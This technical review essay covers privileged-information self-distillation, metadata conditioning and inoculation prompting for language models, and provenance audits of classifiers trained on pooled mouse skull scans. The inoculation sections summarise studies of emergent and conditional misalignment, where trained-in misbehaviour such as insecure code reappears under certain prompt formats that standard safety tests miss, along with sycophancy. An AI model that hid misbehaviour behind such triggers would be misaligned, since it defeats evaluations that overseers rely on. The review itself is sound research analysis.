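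*MASS* (Liu, Noroozi and Madhow, October 2026) also reports the early peak. Over 250 steps of standard self-distillation, the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-4B on a mathematics competition rose quickly at first and later fell.

### Does sampling noise cause the leakage?

Yang and colleagues argue that because the student can't receive the solution, training stores links between problems and their solutions in the student's weights. They call this privileged information leakage. Their argument goes well beyond the theorem, and some of its steps are better supported than others.

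The argument assumes that a problem leaves its solution uncertain. But in the training data each problem comes with one fixed solution, so the problem determines the solution, the mutual information is zero, and a network that memorized every pair could reduce its training loss to zero. Yang and colleagues reply that the solution is still uncertain for a student that can't derive it from the problem. That is reasonable for new problems, and memorization is an unlikely cause of the early decline anyway. A hundred batches of 256 contain 25,600 problems, about a fifth of a collection of 123,000, so the student probably saw most problems at most once. It could still have learned general patterns that link problems to solutions, but a student is supposed to learn many of those patterns.

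If the teacher is fixed, the mutual information doesn't depend on the student's weights, so on average it contributes nothing to the gradient, which determines how training changes those weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the expected gradient "benign". On average, training only pushes the student toward the averaged teacher.

The harm must therefore come from the differences between individual updates. In the equation example, suppose the student gives "Factor" a probability of 50%. A solution that uses factoring raises the score behind that probability by 0.5, and one that completes the square lowers it by 0.5. These changes cancel on average, but any one batch may contain more of one kind of solution. Yang and colleagues argue that these imbalances build up because each update starts from the weights left by earlier updates. They say that once the student is close to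 the averaged teacher, this noise dominates and drives the weights toward links between problems and solutions.

They do not prove this last claim, and the example suggests a reason to doubt it. If chance pushes the student to 60%, a factoring solution raises the score by 0.4 and the other kind lowers it by 0.6. The average push is then −0.1, which moves the student back toward 50%. This noise can keep a student from settling exactly on the averaged teacher, but it doesn't obviously push the student in a harmful direction. All training on random batches has such noise, even when it works well. A large network could behave differently from a single probability, but showing that would take separate evidence.

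*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless states that Yang and colleagues proved the setting to be "fundamentally ill-posed", and bases its remedy on that claim. The proof establishes the lower limit on the loss, but it doesn't show that noise causes the leakage. Yang and colleagues' formula for the amount of noise also omits terms that they acknowledge in their appendix are generally not zero.

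The experiments don't isolate the effect of noise either. Yang and colleagues trained with self-distillation at a learning rate of 0.00001, following earlier work, but trained their own method, which remained stable, at a tenth of that rate. A higher rate makes each update larger and increases the effect of noise. Running both methods at both rates would show how much of the difference comes from the learning rate.

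A changing teacher could also make the student worse. Yang and colleagues describe copying the student's weights into the teacher every 10 steps. If they did this in their runs of standard self-distillation, the averaged teacher was changing too, and a habit that the student picked up could pass to the teacher and then grow stronger in the student. Their appendix describes a feedback loop of this kind, which wouldn't require noise to accumulate in any particular direction.

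### Habits that every version of the teacher shares

Phrases such as "the reference solution says" have a simpler explanation. The mutual information in the theorem measures how much the teacher's words depend on which solution it received. Every version of the teacher received a solution, and these phrases reveal only that fact.

Suppose at some point in an attempt, the teacher gives this phrase a probability of 20% whatever the solution contains. The averaged teacher also gives it 20%. The mutual information for this choice of words is zero, and the student reaches an ideal loss of zero only by using the phrase 20% of the time. Even a student trained perfectly, without any noise, would cite a solution it doesn't have. The words that come next do depend on the solution, so the student has to guess them, much as the radiology model guesses what an earlier scan showed. Yang and colleagues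 make a similar point in their appendix, observing that a student will copy a phrase such as "according to the hint" even if it adds nothing to the reasoning.

This explanation also fits an experiment that Yang and colleagues offer in support of their own. They compared standard self-distillation with two variants, one that trained the student only toward the teacher's most likely token and one that used only the student's most likely token. Mentions of the solution increased in all three cases, fastest with the teacher's top token and slowest with the student's. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to how much information about the solution enters each update. But if the teacher's most likely continuation cites the solution and has a probability of 60%, training only on the teacher's top token raises the target to 100%. The student's top token would rarely be part of such a citation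 at first, so citations would spread more slowly.

To help decide between the explanations, researchers could count how often a fixed teacher uses these phrases when it continues the student's attempts. If the student's rate rises to the teacher's and stops there, imitation is enough to explain the leakage. If it keeps rising, something else is contributing.

The averaged teacher may also pass on something more harmful than an odd phrase. Robert and Qader review several studies in which a teacher with the solution gave lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". A model that already has the answer has little need to reconsider, whichever solution it received, so averaging over solutions doesn't restore the hesitation. The student may then learn to stop checking its work when it still needs to, just as the model that copied the doctor never learned to order a blood test. The loss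 that Yang and colleagues call ideal is ideal for imitating the averaged teacher, but not necessarily for solving problems without the solution.

In one study in the review, self-distillation reduced the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms. In another, it made Qwen3-8B slightly more reliable but less varied. The share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

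Liu and colleagues tried to bring the teacher closer to an average over many solutions. Since they had only one solution per problem, they hid different parts of it from several copies of the teacher and averaged the copies' predictions. This average gave more support to a different correct solution than a teacher with the full solution did. On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.7% with their method and 62.7% with standard self-distillation. The model's use of hesitant words dipped slightly and then recovered with their method, but kept falling with standard self-distillation. These results suggest that dependence on a particular solution is part of the problem. However, their method also changes how much weight each token gets and which parts of the solution it hides, so averaging may not account for the whole gain. Every copy of the teacher also still had part of the solution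 and could cite it.

### A case without growing leakage

Leakage does not always increase. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (February 2026), Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues trained models on TauBench, a test in which a model handles requests from a simulated customer and uses software tools, for example to look up an order. The privileged information came from a stronger model's successful attempts. Depending on the experiment, the teacher was told which tools the stronger model had used, was told both the tools and their exact inputs, or was given a hint that summarized the attempt.

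They searched the models' messages for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged". These words became more common in attempts that the teacher wrote during training, when it did have the information it was referring to. When they tested the student version of Qwen3-8B without the information, the words did not become noticeably more common over 300 training steps.

The extra information also helped. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning test, Qwen3-8B completed 27.5% of held-out tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning and 37.5% after on-policy self-distillation. On TauBench's retail tasks, the figures were 23.9% and 27.3%.

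This is good evidence that a model can learn from a better-informed teacher without citing the teacher's information more and more often. It is weaker evidence against Yang and colleagues' findings, because the experiments differ. Penaloza and colleagues searched for a few words, which would miss the phrase "the reference solution" and any student that silently relied on a guess. They also penalized those words in their final experiments, and they rewarded the model for completing the task, while standard self-distillation only rewards agreement with the teacher. A student that acted on imaginary information would often fail its task and lose the reward.

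One comparison suggests that suspicious phrases themselves do little harm. In a version that trained only the teacher directly, the penalty made leakage less common but barely changed performance. Counting these phrases may therefore be a poor way to measure how much a model's performance suffers.

### How much does the solution contribute?

Most of these experiments compare a self-distilled model with the original model or with a different training method, so they can't show what the solution contributed. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chow and colleagues ran a control in which the teacher receives no solution.

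They could do this because their teacher had a second advantage. Some language models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before they answer. The teacher was in thinking mode, while the student answered directly in at most 1,024 tokens. Without the solution, the two still gave different probabilities, so the student had something to learn. Zhang and colleagues then tested the student in thinking mode on 384 new problems. The table shows how much the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B had improved after 100 steps:

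| What the teacher received | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 1.80 |
| The problem and another problem's answer | 1.67 |
| The problem and its answer | 2.41 |
| The problem and a full record of the reasoning | 2.38 |
| The problem and a polished solution | 3.10 |

Most of the improvement came without the solution, and even a wrong answer did about as well as none. The polished solution added 1.30 points (confidence interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of help. The content still mattered somewhat, since accuracy was about two points lower when Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution with a solution to a different problem. The model was still ahead of its starting point after 100 steps, so training does not always peak early and then lose the whole gain.

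Results from a second model, SmolLM3-3B, are more direct evidence that sampling noise is not the full explanation. After 50 steps, students whose teacher had the full reasoning were two points ahead of those whose teacher had only the problem. By step 100, both groups had fallen below the original model, and the group without a solution had fallen further. That group had no R, so the mutual information in Yang and colleagues' theorem was zero and no solution could leak. Self-distillation can therefore make a model worse for other reasons, and in this case the solution reduced the decline.

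The way the student answered during training mattered even more. When Zhang and colleagues kept the problems, solutions and final test the same but let the student write long answers in thinking mode, training made the student worse at the test instead of better. After 50 steps, this happened with all three kinds of help they tried on Qwen and with the full reasoning on SmolLM3.

They also checked whether lost hesitation could explain the reversal. The teacher made words such as "wait" and "check" less likely in both settings, although training helped in one and hurt in the other. Removing the training pressure on those words in the short-answer setting hardly changed how often the student used them and did not improve its accuracy. Lost hesitation may still do harm, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two settings.

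The cause of the reversal is uncertain because several things changed at once. The student's answers were much longer in thinking mode, but training still covered only the first 1,024 tokens, so most of its reasoning got no feedback. Extending the feedback to 4,096 tokens or spreading it across the answer did not clearly improve accuracy when Zhang and colleagues compared models after the same number of steps.

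## Metadata supplied in training and withheld in use

Unlike self-distillation, where only the teacher receives the solution, metadata conditioning gives the extra information to the model itself. Developers put a label, such as a web address, topic or style, before each training document, but people who use the trained model usually type a question without one.

A label can make a document easier to predict. For example, web pages about the Apple executive Tim Cook range from biographies to jokes about cooking, and a page's URL often indicates which kind it is.

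### Training with web addresses

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model used the domain name but did not learn to predict it. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they left out the domain names.

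They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and tested them without addresses. The scores are averages over ten tasks, mostly questions about science and common sense:

| Training documents | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on all documents | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90% of documents, mixed throughout training | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |

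Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so training with the addresses took a third less data. The gain of one point is small, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but they also found gains at three other model sizes and on two other collections of web text. The model trained with addresses was no better at predicting text in general, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.2 after ordinary training.

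The cooldown also didn't erase what the model had learned about addresses. On a commonsense test with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% after a trivia site's address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

The wording of the addresses doesn't explain the benefit. The average was still 56.7 when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string that identified only which documents came from the same site. With endings such as "org", which group very different sites together, the average was 56.2.

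Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, also found that labels have to be specific to help. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on nine tasks. The average was 46.7 with ordinary training and 47.7 with full web addresses. Adding a two-digit score for educational quality raised the average to 47.3, but a score rounded to one of three levels did not. Topic descriptions written freely by a language model also gave 47.3, while a fixed set of 576 categories gave no gain. Some of the benefit may not depend on information about the document, because putting the same five meaningless tokens before every document gave 47.1.

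Developers of large models have adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example.

### Grammars with known metadata

It is hard to know how much a web address adds to what a page already reveals. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing a language in which they controlled the metadata.

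The sequences came from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. For example, one rule might replace S with A B, and later rules might replace A with 0 0 1 and B with 1 1, giving 00111. The grammars had five rounds of replacement, and each symbol became two or three new ones, so a finished sequence had between 32 and 243 symbols. Each round used one of two sets of rules, chosen at random and applied to the whole sequence. The metadata, written j, are these five choices, which give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars.

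Higuchi and colleagues trained small language models with 0, 1, 3 or 5 of the choices written before the sequence as metadata. For the models trained with metadata, the choices appeared before only half of the training sequences. Blank tokens replaced them in the other half and in the main tests, so the models had already been trained on inputs without metadata.

When the test included metadata, the models trained with metadata predicted the next token much better. Without metadata, all four kinds of model had nearly the same loss. After five tokens, the loss was 0.8867 for the models trained with 0, 1 or 3 choices and 0.8866 for those trained with 5. After 50 tokens, all four losses were between 0.7479 and 0.7484. The models' probabilities were also about equally well calibrated.

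The results changed when the models had to finish a sequence on their own. Higuchi and colleagues gave them the opening tokens of a sequence and checked whether the completed sequence followed the rules. The table shows the share that did:

| Choices revealed in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
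| 1 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with three or five choices almost always failed, while the model trained without metadata usually succeeded. With 25-token prompts, the models trained with one or three choices scored about six percentage points higher than the model trained without metadata, and the five-choice model's advantage was too small to be meaningful.

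Higuchi and colleagues then tested whether the models' hidden states encoded the grammar. They froze each model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the five grammar choices from those states. With only the first five tokens, probe accuracy was around chance (1 in 32, or about 3%, for all five choices) for models trained with three or five choices as metadata, and clearly better for the model trained without metadata. By 50 to 100 tokens, most of the gap had disappeared.

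### Two steps of inference

Higuchi and colleagues explain these results by splitting the prediction into steps. For a prompt x, a continuation y and a grammar G,

p(y | x) = sum over j and G of p(y | x, G) × p(G | x, j) × p(j | x).

To continue a prompt x without metadata, a model has to infer the metadata j from the prompt, use them to identify the grammar, and then generate the rest of the sequence. If a training sequence comes with its metadata, the model can skip the inference p(j | x), so it gets less practice at that step and more at the later ones. The lack of practice matters most when the prompt is short, because p(j | x) is then hard to estimate. A long prompt makes the metadata obvious, and the extra practice at the later steps can then help.

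The models had some training in inferring the metadata, because it was blank in half of their training sequences. The model that Gao and colleagues trained with an address on every document had no such training, and its score of 50.3 shows how much worse the results can be. The cooldown corrects this by training the model on documents without addresses.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the equal losses. A model that can't infer the grammar from five tokens should also be worse at predicting the sixth, and these models weren't. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the models are worse at inferring the metadata but better at using them, and that the two effects cancel out. But the effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position and for every amount of metadata, even late in a sequence, where the probes found little remaining weakness in inference.

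Alternatively, the models may have made nearly the same predictions, and generating whole sequences magnified small differences. On one-token prompts, the model trained with one choice scored 0.200 with a spread of 0.400, which is what five runs would give if one always succeeded and four always failed. This could happen if the models always wrote the most likely next token, so that each short prompt had only one completion. Two models can agree closely on the probabilities and still rank the top two tokens differently, and one wrong token can spoil the sequence. Chance alone can't explain the failure, because the models trained with all five choices scored 0.000 with no spread, and the deficit also appeared in the probes, which didn't involve generation. But the failure seems narrower than a general inability to predict from short prompts.

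The result also doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues' finding that probes predicted a document's topic, quality and author more accurately from models trained with metadata. Their probes used the model's state after up to 100 tokens, by which point most of the gap in the grammar experiment had closed. Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it, so that the model had to infer from the text what a label at the front would have supplied. With detailed topic descriptions, this worked as well as putting the label first, averaging 47.3. With web addresses, the average was only 46.8.

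### Which kind of failure is it?

One effect of removing metadata is an ordinary drop in performance. In the grammar experiment, this drop is the difference between the low loss with metadata and the higher loss that all the models shared without it.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labeled with the web address, country and continent. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes the census, where the answer depends on the country but the question doesn't identify it. For pairs of countries, they counted how often a model's preference switched to the right answer for each country. When the prompt named the country, a model with 3 billion parameters did this for 24.1% of pairs if it had trained with the labels and 21.4% if it had not. When the prompt left the country out, the two questions were identical, so no model could answer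 them differently.

Missing information can't explain the fall from 0.810 to 0.000 on five-token prompts. Both models received the same five tokens, and the model trained without metadata produced a valid sequence from them 81% of the time. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' model trained with an address on every document scored 5.4 points below a model trained without addresses, although both had the same information in the test. Some of that gap may come from the unfamiliar format of a document without an address. The blank tokens rule out that explanation in the grammar experiment.

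A false dependence doesn't explain the results either. The link between the rules and the sequences was the same in training and testing, and no choice had become more or less common. Longer prompts also had the opposite effect from what a false dependence would produce. A clearer scanner mark makes a model with a false dependence worse once the disease rates have reversed, because the model can identify the hospital with more certainty. In the grammar experiment, more evidence about the metadata raised accuracy from 0.000 at five tokens to 0.740 at ten.

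This is a third kind of failure, in which a model doesn't infer something that training often supplied. Comparing the model with one that never received the metadata tests for this failure. If the two do equally well, any remaining drop in performance comes from the missing information. If the model trained with metadata does worse on the same inputs, and the relationships in the data haven't changed, it is failing to use information that the inputs still contain.

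The two hospitals show how the three differ. Suppose a model trains with the hospital's name in a separate field, which is later left blank:

- If someone has cropped out the scanner mark, the rise in log loss from 0.645 to 0.881 bits is ordinary loss, as before.
- If the mark is still there, a model that can read it stays at 0.645. A model that always took the hospital from the name field may never have learned to read the mark. If it falls back on the sign alone, its loss is also 0.881, but this time the increase was avoidable.
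- If the disease then becomes equally common at both hospitals, the model that reads the mark and applies the old rates rises to 1.160. The model that can't read the mark stays at 0.881.

In the last case, the model avoids a false dependence because it fails to infer the hospital. A developer who doesn't want a model to rely on some feature of the training data might therefore name that feature during training and leave the name out when the model is used.

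### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups proposed a method of this kind in separate papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). They start from training examples that show both a wanted and an unwanted trait. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, train the model on the unchanged answers, and then use the model without the instruction.

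Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a false dependence. They selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning the ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. They trained language models on these reviews and tested them on reviews with the opposite pattern. Ordinary training greatly reduced accuracy. For the inoculated models, they added a statement to the training reviews, such as that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. The best statement recovered most of the lost accuracy. Statements about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

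Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising, which weakens the pressure on the model to change its general behavior. For example, a model might answer a question in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to. If the choice is between two languages, training on a Spanish answer raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to one minus the current probability of Spanish. That difference is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it.

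In one experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded only the Spanish examples in training, the model never used Spanish without that instruction. This is weak evidence for the proposed explanation, though, because every training example without an instruction was in French, and the model may have learned that pattern. Another experiment avoids this problem. All the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and all came with the same instruction to speak Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

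The method can also reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across three models with 6.9 billion parameters. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a reduction of 75–90% when they used the method in reinforcement learning for a production model, according to Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *Inoculation Adapters*.

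### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model may still have the unwanted trait but show it only in certain contexts. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) argues that a model can learn to show whatever it was trained on only when the fixed text from its training prompts is present. In some of the paper's seven setups, unrelated prompts also suppressed traits, and inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. When Riché and Warncke replaced the single prompt with thousands of paraphrases, the wanted trait usually recovered, but in most setups the unwanted one did too. With insecure code, paraphrasing removed the entire benefit of inoculation.

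The prompt's absence at test time can't fully explain why inoculation prompting works. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts asking for the trait worked better than placebo prompts, and that some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present in the test. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which brought out more of the trait before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.90 for the restaurant reviews.

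A standard safety test can miss a trait that depends on context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first demonstrated this without inoculation in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Like the scanner mark, the format was a proxy for the part of the training data that contained the bad behavior.

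Inoculated models had the same weakness. The original instruction brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues found that this effect weakened but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that restore the behavior most strongly produce internal states closer to those produced by the training instruction. These findings suggest that the model learned to link the trait to a training context and can infer that context from partial evidence, much as the grammar models inferred their metadata from longer prompts.

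Moving the inoculation to an earlier stage of training did not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as the label. Prompts that described the assistant as "in quarantine mode", without using the token, had no effect on misalignment before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, but increased it afterward.

Inoculation also requires the developer to know about the unwanted trait in advance, and small changes in wording can matter. In an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, Wichers and colleagues told a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake, though a good answer must correct it as well as avoid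 agreeing with it.

The method is also unreliable when an instruction can't bring out the trait, because the model refuses or lacks the ability. Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it while training the model on the main task, then removed it. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher the model could not yet use. An instruction did not stop the model from learning the cipher. The adapter largely did, and the model still learned some French. The basic version of the adapter also left fewer and weaker triggers than an instruction did. Across nine setups, however, it preserved less of the wanted trait, and the results varied too much to establish the size of the overall improvement.

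## Auditing a model against its provenance records

A developer who has a model's test predictions and a record of each example's source can check how closely the predictions follow the source, without retraining the model or altering its inputs. Schuler and Schuler combined six such checks, all familiar kinds of analysis, and applied them to two networks trained on pooled scans of mouse skulls.

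### Two networks that looked good

The 5,814 scans came from MusMorph, a public database that Devine, Vidal-García and colleagues (2022) described in *MusMorph, a database of standardized mouse morphology data for morphometric meta-analyses*. Some of the 23 contributing studies scanned both mutant mice and normal mice as controls, while others contributed only mutants. Four studies, called strain panels, surveyed natural variation between strains and contributed only normal mice, which the database labels as controls.

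Schuler and Schuler trained one network to tell mutants from controls and another to assign each mutant one of 16 gene labels. They divided the mice at random into training, validation and test sets, balancing sex and age group. The first network correctly classified 87.2% of 422 test mice, half of them controls. The second assigned the correct label to 84.8% of 132 test mutants.

Even the second network's mistakes looked encouraging. Of its 20 errors, six confused one member of the Sprouty gene family with another, and five confused three labels associated with a single regulatory region of DNA with one another. A biologist could easily conclude that the network had learned which mutations affect the skull in similar ways.

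### Check 1: count the labels from each source

The first check is a table of how many examples of each label came from each source. Every gene label in this collection came from a single study. Six labels were each the only one from their study, so a network that recognized the study would get them right. The other ten came from two studies. The Spry study contributed three Sprouty genes, each on the same three strains of mouse. The Enhancer study contributed seven labels, each on one of three strains. A mouse's study and strain therefore narrow its label to at most three possibilities.

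Conditional entropy summarizes the table. The gene label of a test mouse has an entropy of 3.86 bits, which falls to 1.21 bits when the study is known, so knowing the study removes 69% of the uncertainty. Whether a mouse was a mutant or a control also depended on its study, though less strongly. The strain panels supplied 78% of the controls, and the studies with both groups had only about one control for every four mutants.

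This check examines only the data, so it can't establish whether a network used the study each example came from, or which of the differences between studies (scanner, breeding, strain) it might have used.

### Check 2: predict the label from the source alone

The second check is to fit a classifier to the provenance records without any images, then compare the network's accuracy with the classifier's rather than with random guessing.

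A classifier given only the study each mouse came from distinguished mutants from controls with 87.4% accuracy, slightly better than the network, which used the images and misclassified 54 of the 422 test mice. The test set had 211 mutants, 158 controls from the strain panels and 53 controls from studies that also supplied mutants. A rule that labels every strain-panel mouse a control and every other mouse a mutant gets only those 53 wrong, so it is right for 369 of the 422, which is also 87.4%.

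For the gene labels, the baseline received the study, strain, sex, age group, treatment and zygosity (whether one or both copies of the gene carried the mutation). It labeled 72.0% of the mice correctly, and the network labeled 84.8% correctly, a difference of 17 mice. We can't conclude that 72 points of the network's accuracy came from provenance, because a network that had learned the true effect of each mutation would have been right about many of the same mice.

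Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, ran a similar baseline on a popular collection of brain scans, in which scans with and without tumors came from different sources. They trained a simple classifier to detect tumors using only properties of each image file, such as its size, pixel dimensions and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.959. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 0.967, and the best of nine networks scored 0.989. The networks could not have read the file properties, because they received only the pixels of resized images. Vangala and colleagues therefore take the similar scores to mean that the file properties and the pixels are about equally informative, not that the classifiers rely on the same cues. The networks might have used the tumors or traces of the source in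 the pixels.

A baseline also has to use the same split as the model. On a collection of chest X-rays, a baseline that predicted diagnosis from file properties had a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation within the training set but 0.496, no better than guessing, on the official test set. The link between file properties and diagnosis in the training data didn't carry over to the test data.

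Text collections can have the same fault. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency. The subject field alone identified every fake article, because the real and fake articles had no subject headings in common. Removing that field, the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered the F1 score of a classifier that read the text only from 0.994 to 0.981 (a perfect score is 1). Verma concludes that the remaining clues were spread across the publishers' writing styles. On LIAR, a separately built collection of fact-checked claims, three models trained on the news articles had AUCs of only 0.54–0.57. LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, so the change of format may explain part of that failure.

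A system can score low on this check and still ignore the evidence it is given. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) built an artificial benchmark whose questions came with evidence for answering them. A metadata baseline reached only 64% of the full system's accuracy. When Shao gave each question the evidence from a different one, the system's accuracy did not change, so it had not been using the evidence. Shao constructed this case deliberately and did not find a natural benchmark like it.

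### Check 3: test within each source

The third check compares only examples from the same source, where recognizing the source can't help. The first network's specificity, the share of controls it correctly identified, was 0.796 on all the test controls but 0.321 on the 53 from studies that also supplied mutants. It classified 68% of these 53 normal mice as mutants, compared with 4% of the normal mice from the strain panels. Among the 53, it misclassified every mouse whose strain derived from C57BL/6J, a common laboratory strain. In training, nearly all the mice with that background, mutant or normal, had come from the same studies.

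Raising the threshold for calling a mouse a mutant did not solve the problem. Schuler and Schuler would have needed a threshold of 0.9999983 to classify 80% of such controls correctly in the validation set, and the network would then have missed many mutants.

The network's AUC was 0.927 on the full test set but 0.729 on mice from the nine studies that had both groups in the test set. On the remaining mice, whose study was enough to determine the label, it was 0.992. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for how a combined AUC can hide weak performance within groups:

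combined AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups.

Here λ is the share of positive-negative pairs in which both cases come from the same group. The two hospitals give 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, and 80,000 of these are from the same hospital, so λ is 0.32. A classifier that reads only the scanner mark can't rank two patients from the same hospital, so its AUC within hospitals is 0.5. It correctly ranks 160,000 of the 170,000 pairs from different hospitals, or 94.1%. Its combined AUC is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.941 = 0.80. With many small sources, λ is close to zero and the combined AUC almost entirely reflects comparisons between sources.

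Bulut applied the formula to claims that a language model's internal state can be used to predict, within a few words, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. In a reconstruction of one such result, the AUC after four tokens was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. The internal state had predicted how hard a problem was, but not whether a particular attempt at it would succeed. In a collection of 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that used no information from the attempt itself had an AUC of 0.873.

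The mouse AUC of 0.729 still combines nine studies, so most of the pairs it compares are also of mice from different studies. Only three studies had more than five controls in the test set. Within them, the AUC was 0.85 for Spry, 0.77 for Longshanks (mice bred for long legs) and 0.59 for Enhancer. For gene labels, the second network was right for 50–85% of mice within each group that shared a study and strain, compared with 48–54% for always choosing the group's most common label. The network could not tell *Isl1* and *Msx1* apart at all.

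So the networks had learned something beyond study and strain, but this check can't show that it was skull shape. Sex and zygosity were unevenly distributed even within these groups, and in one Enhancer group, zygosity alone separated the labels almost completely. Mice from the same study could also have been scanned on different machines.

Schuler and Schuler also tested whether the problem came from using deep networks. They trained a conventional classifier on the positions of 94 landmarks on each skull. Its balanced accuracy was 0.829 on the full test set but near chance on the studies that had both groups. The problem remained with a different method, which suggests that it came from how the collection was put together.

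### Checks 4 to 6: examine the errors

The fourth check measures how much probability a model assigns to labels from an example's own source, and how often its errors are labels from a different source. On average, the gene-label network assigned 98.8% of its probability to labels from the mouse's own study. In 18 of its 20 errors, it predicted another label from the same study and strain, and in the other two it predicted a label from a different study. Telling the network which study each mouse came from and restricting it to that study's labels would not have raised its overall accuracy.

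This is what a network that recognized the study would do. But a network that identified every mutation by its effect on the skull would also choose labels from the right study, because each label occurs in only one study. Errors that cross studies could help distinguish the two explanations, but there were only two such errors.

The fifth check tests whether the network confuses labels from the same study and strain more often than chance would predict. If each error fell at random on one of the 15 wrong labels, an error on a Sprouty gene would stay within its study and strain with probability 2/15, because two other labels share them. For a label that shares its study and strain with only one other, the probability would be 1/15. Summed over the 20 errors, these probabilities give an expected 2.2 errors within the same study and strain, but the network made 18. Only eight of the 120 pairs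 of labels share a study and strain. The network confused all eight at least once, but only two of the other 112.

This explains why the errors seemed to reflect biology. Researchers tend to study related genes together. The Spry study bred three Sprouty mutations onto the same strains to compare them, and the labels *Twist1*, *Ctcf* and *Hdac9* came from one group's work on one regulatory region. A network that confuses labels from the same study will therefore confuse related genes, even if it has learned nothing about their effects. The comparison with chance does not rule out real similarity, and the Spry study reported similar skull changes for two of its genes on some strains. But the errors are not additional evidence that the network learned biology.

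The sixth check is whether a pattern in the errors recurs in another part of the data. In the test set, the network often misclassified *Spry4* as one of the other two Sprouty genes, which might suggest that *Spry4* has a milder effect. In the validation set, it tended to miss *Spry2* instead. The direction of the confusion between *Hdac9* and *Twist1* also reversed. Twelve of the 16 labels had fewer than ten mice in the test set, so such patterns could easily be due to chance. Even a pattern that appears in both sets might not hold elsewhere, because both sets come from the same studies.

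### Why the usual evaluation missed the problem

Schuler and Schuler followed common good practice by keeping each mouse out of the test set if it was in the training set. But their random split put mice from the same study and strain, usually with the same label, in both sets. A network could therefore score well on a new mouse by recognizing where it came from.

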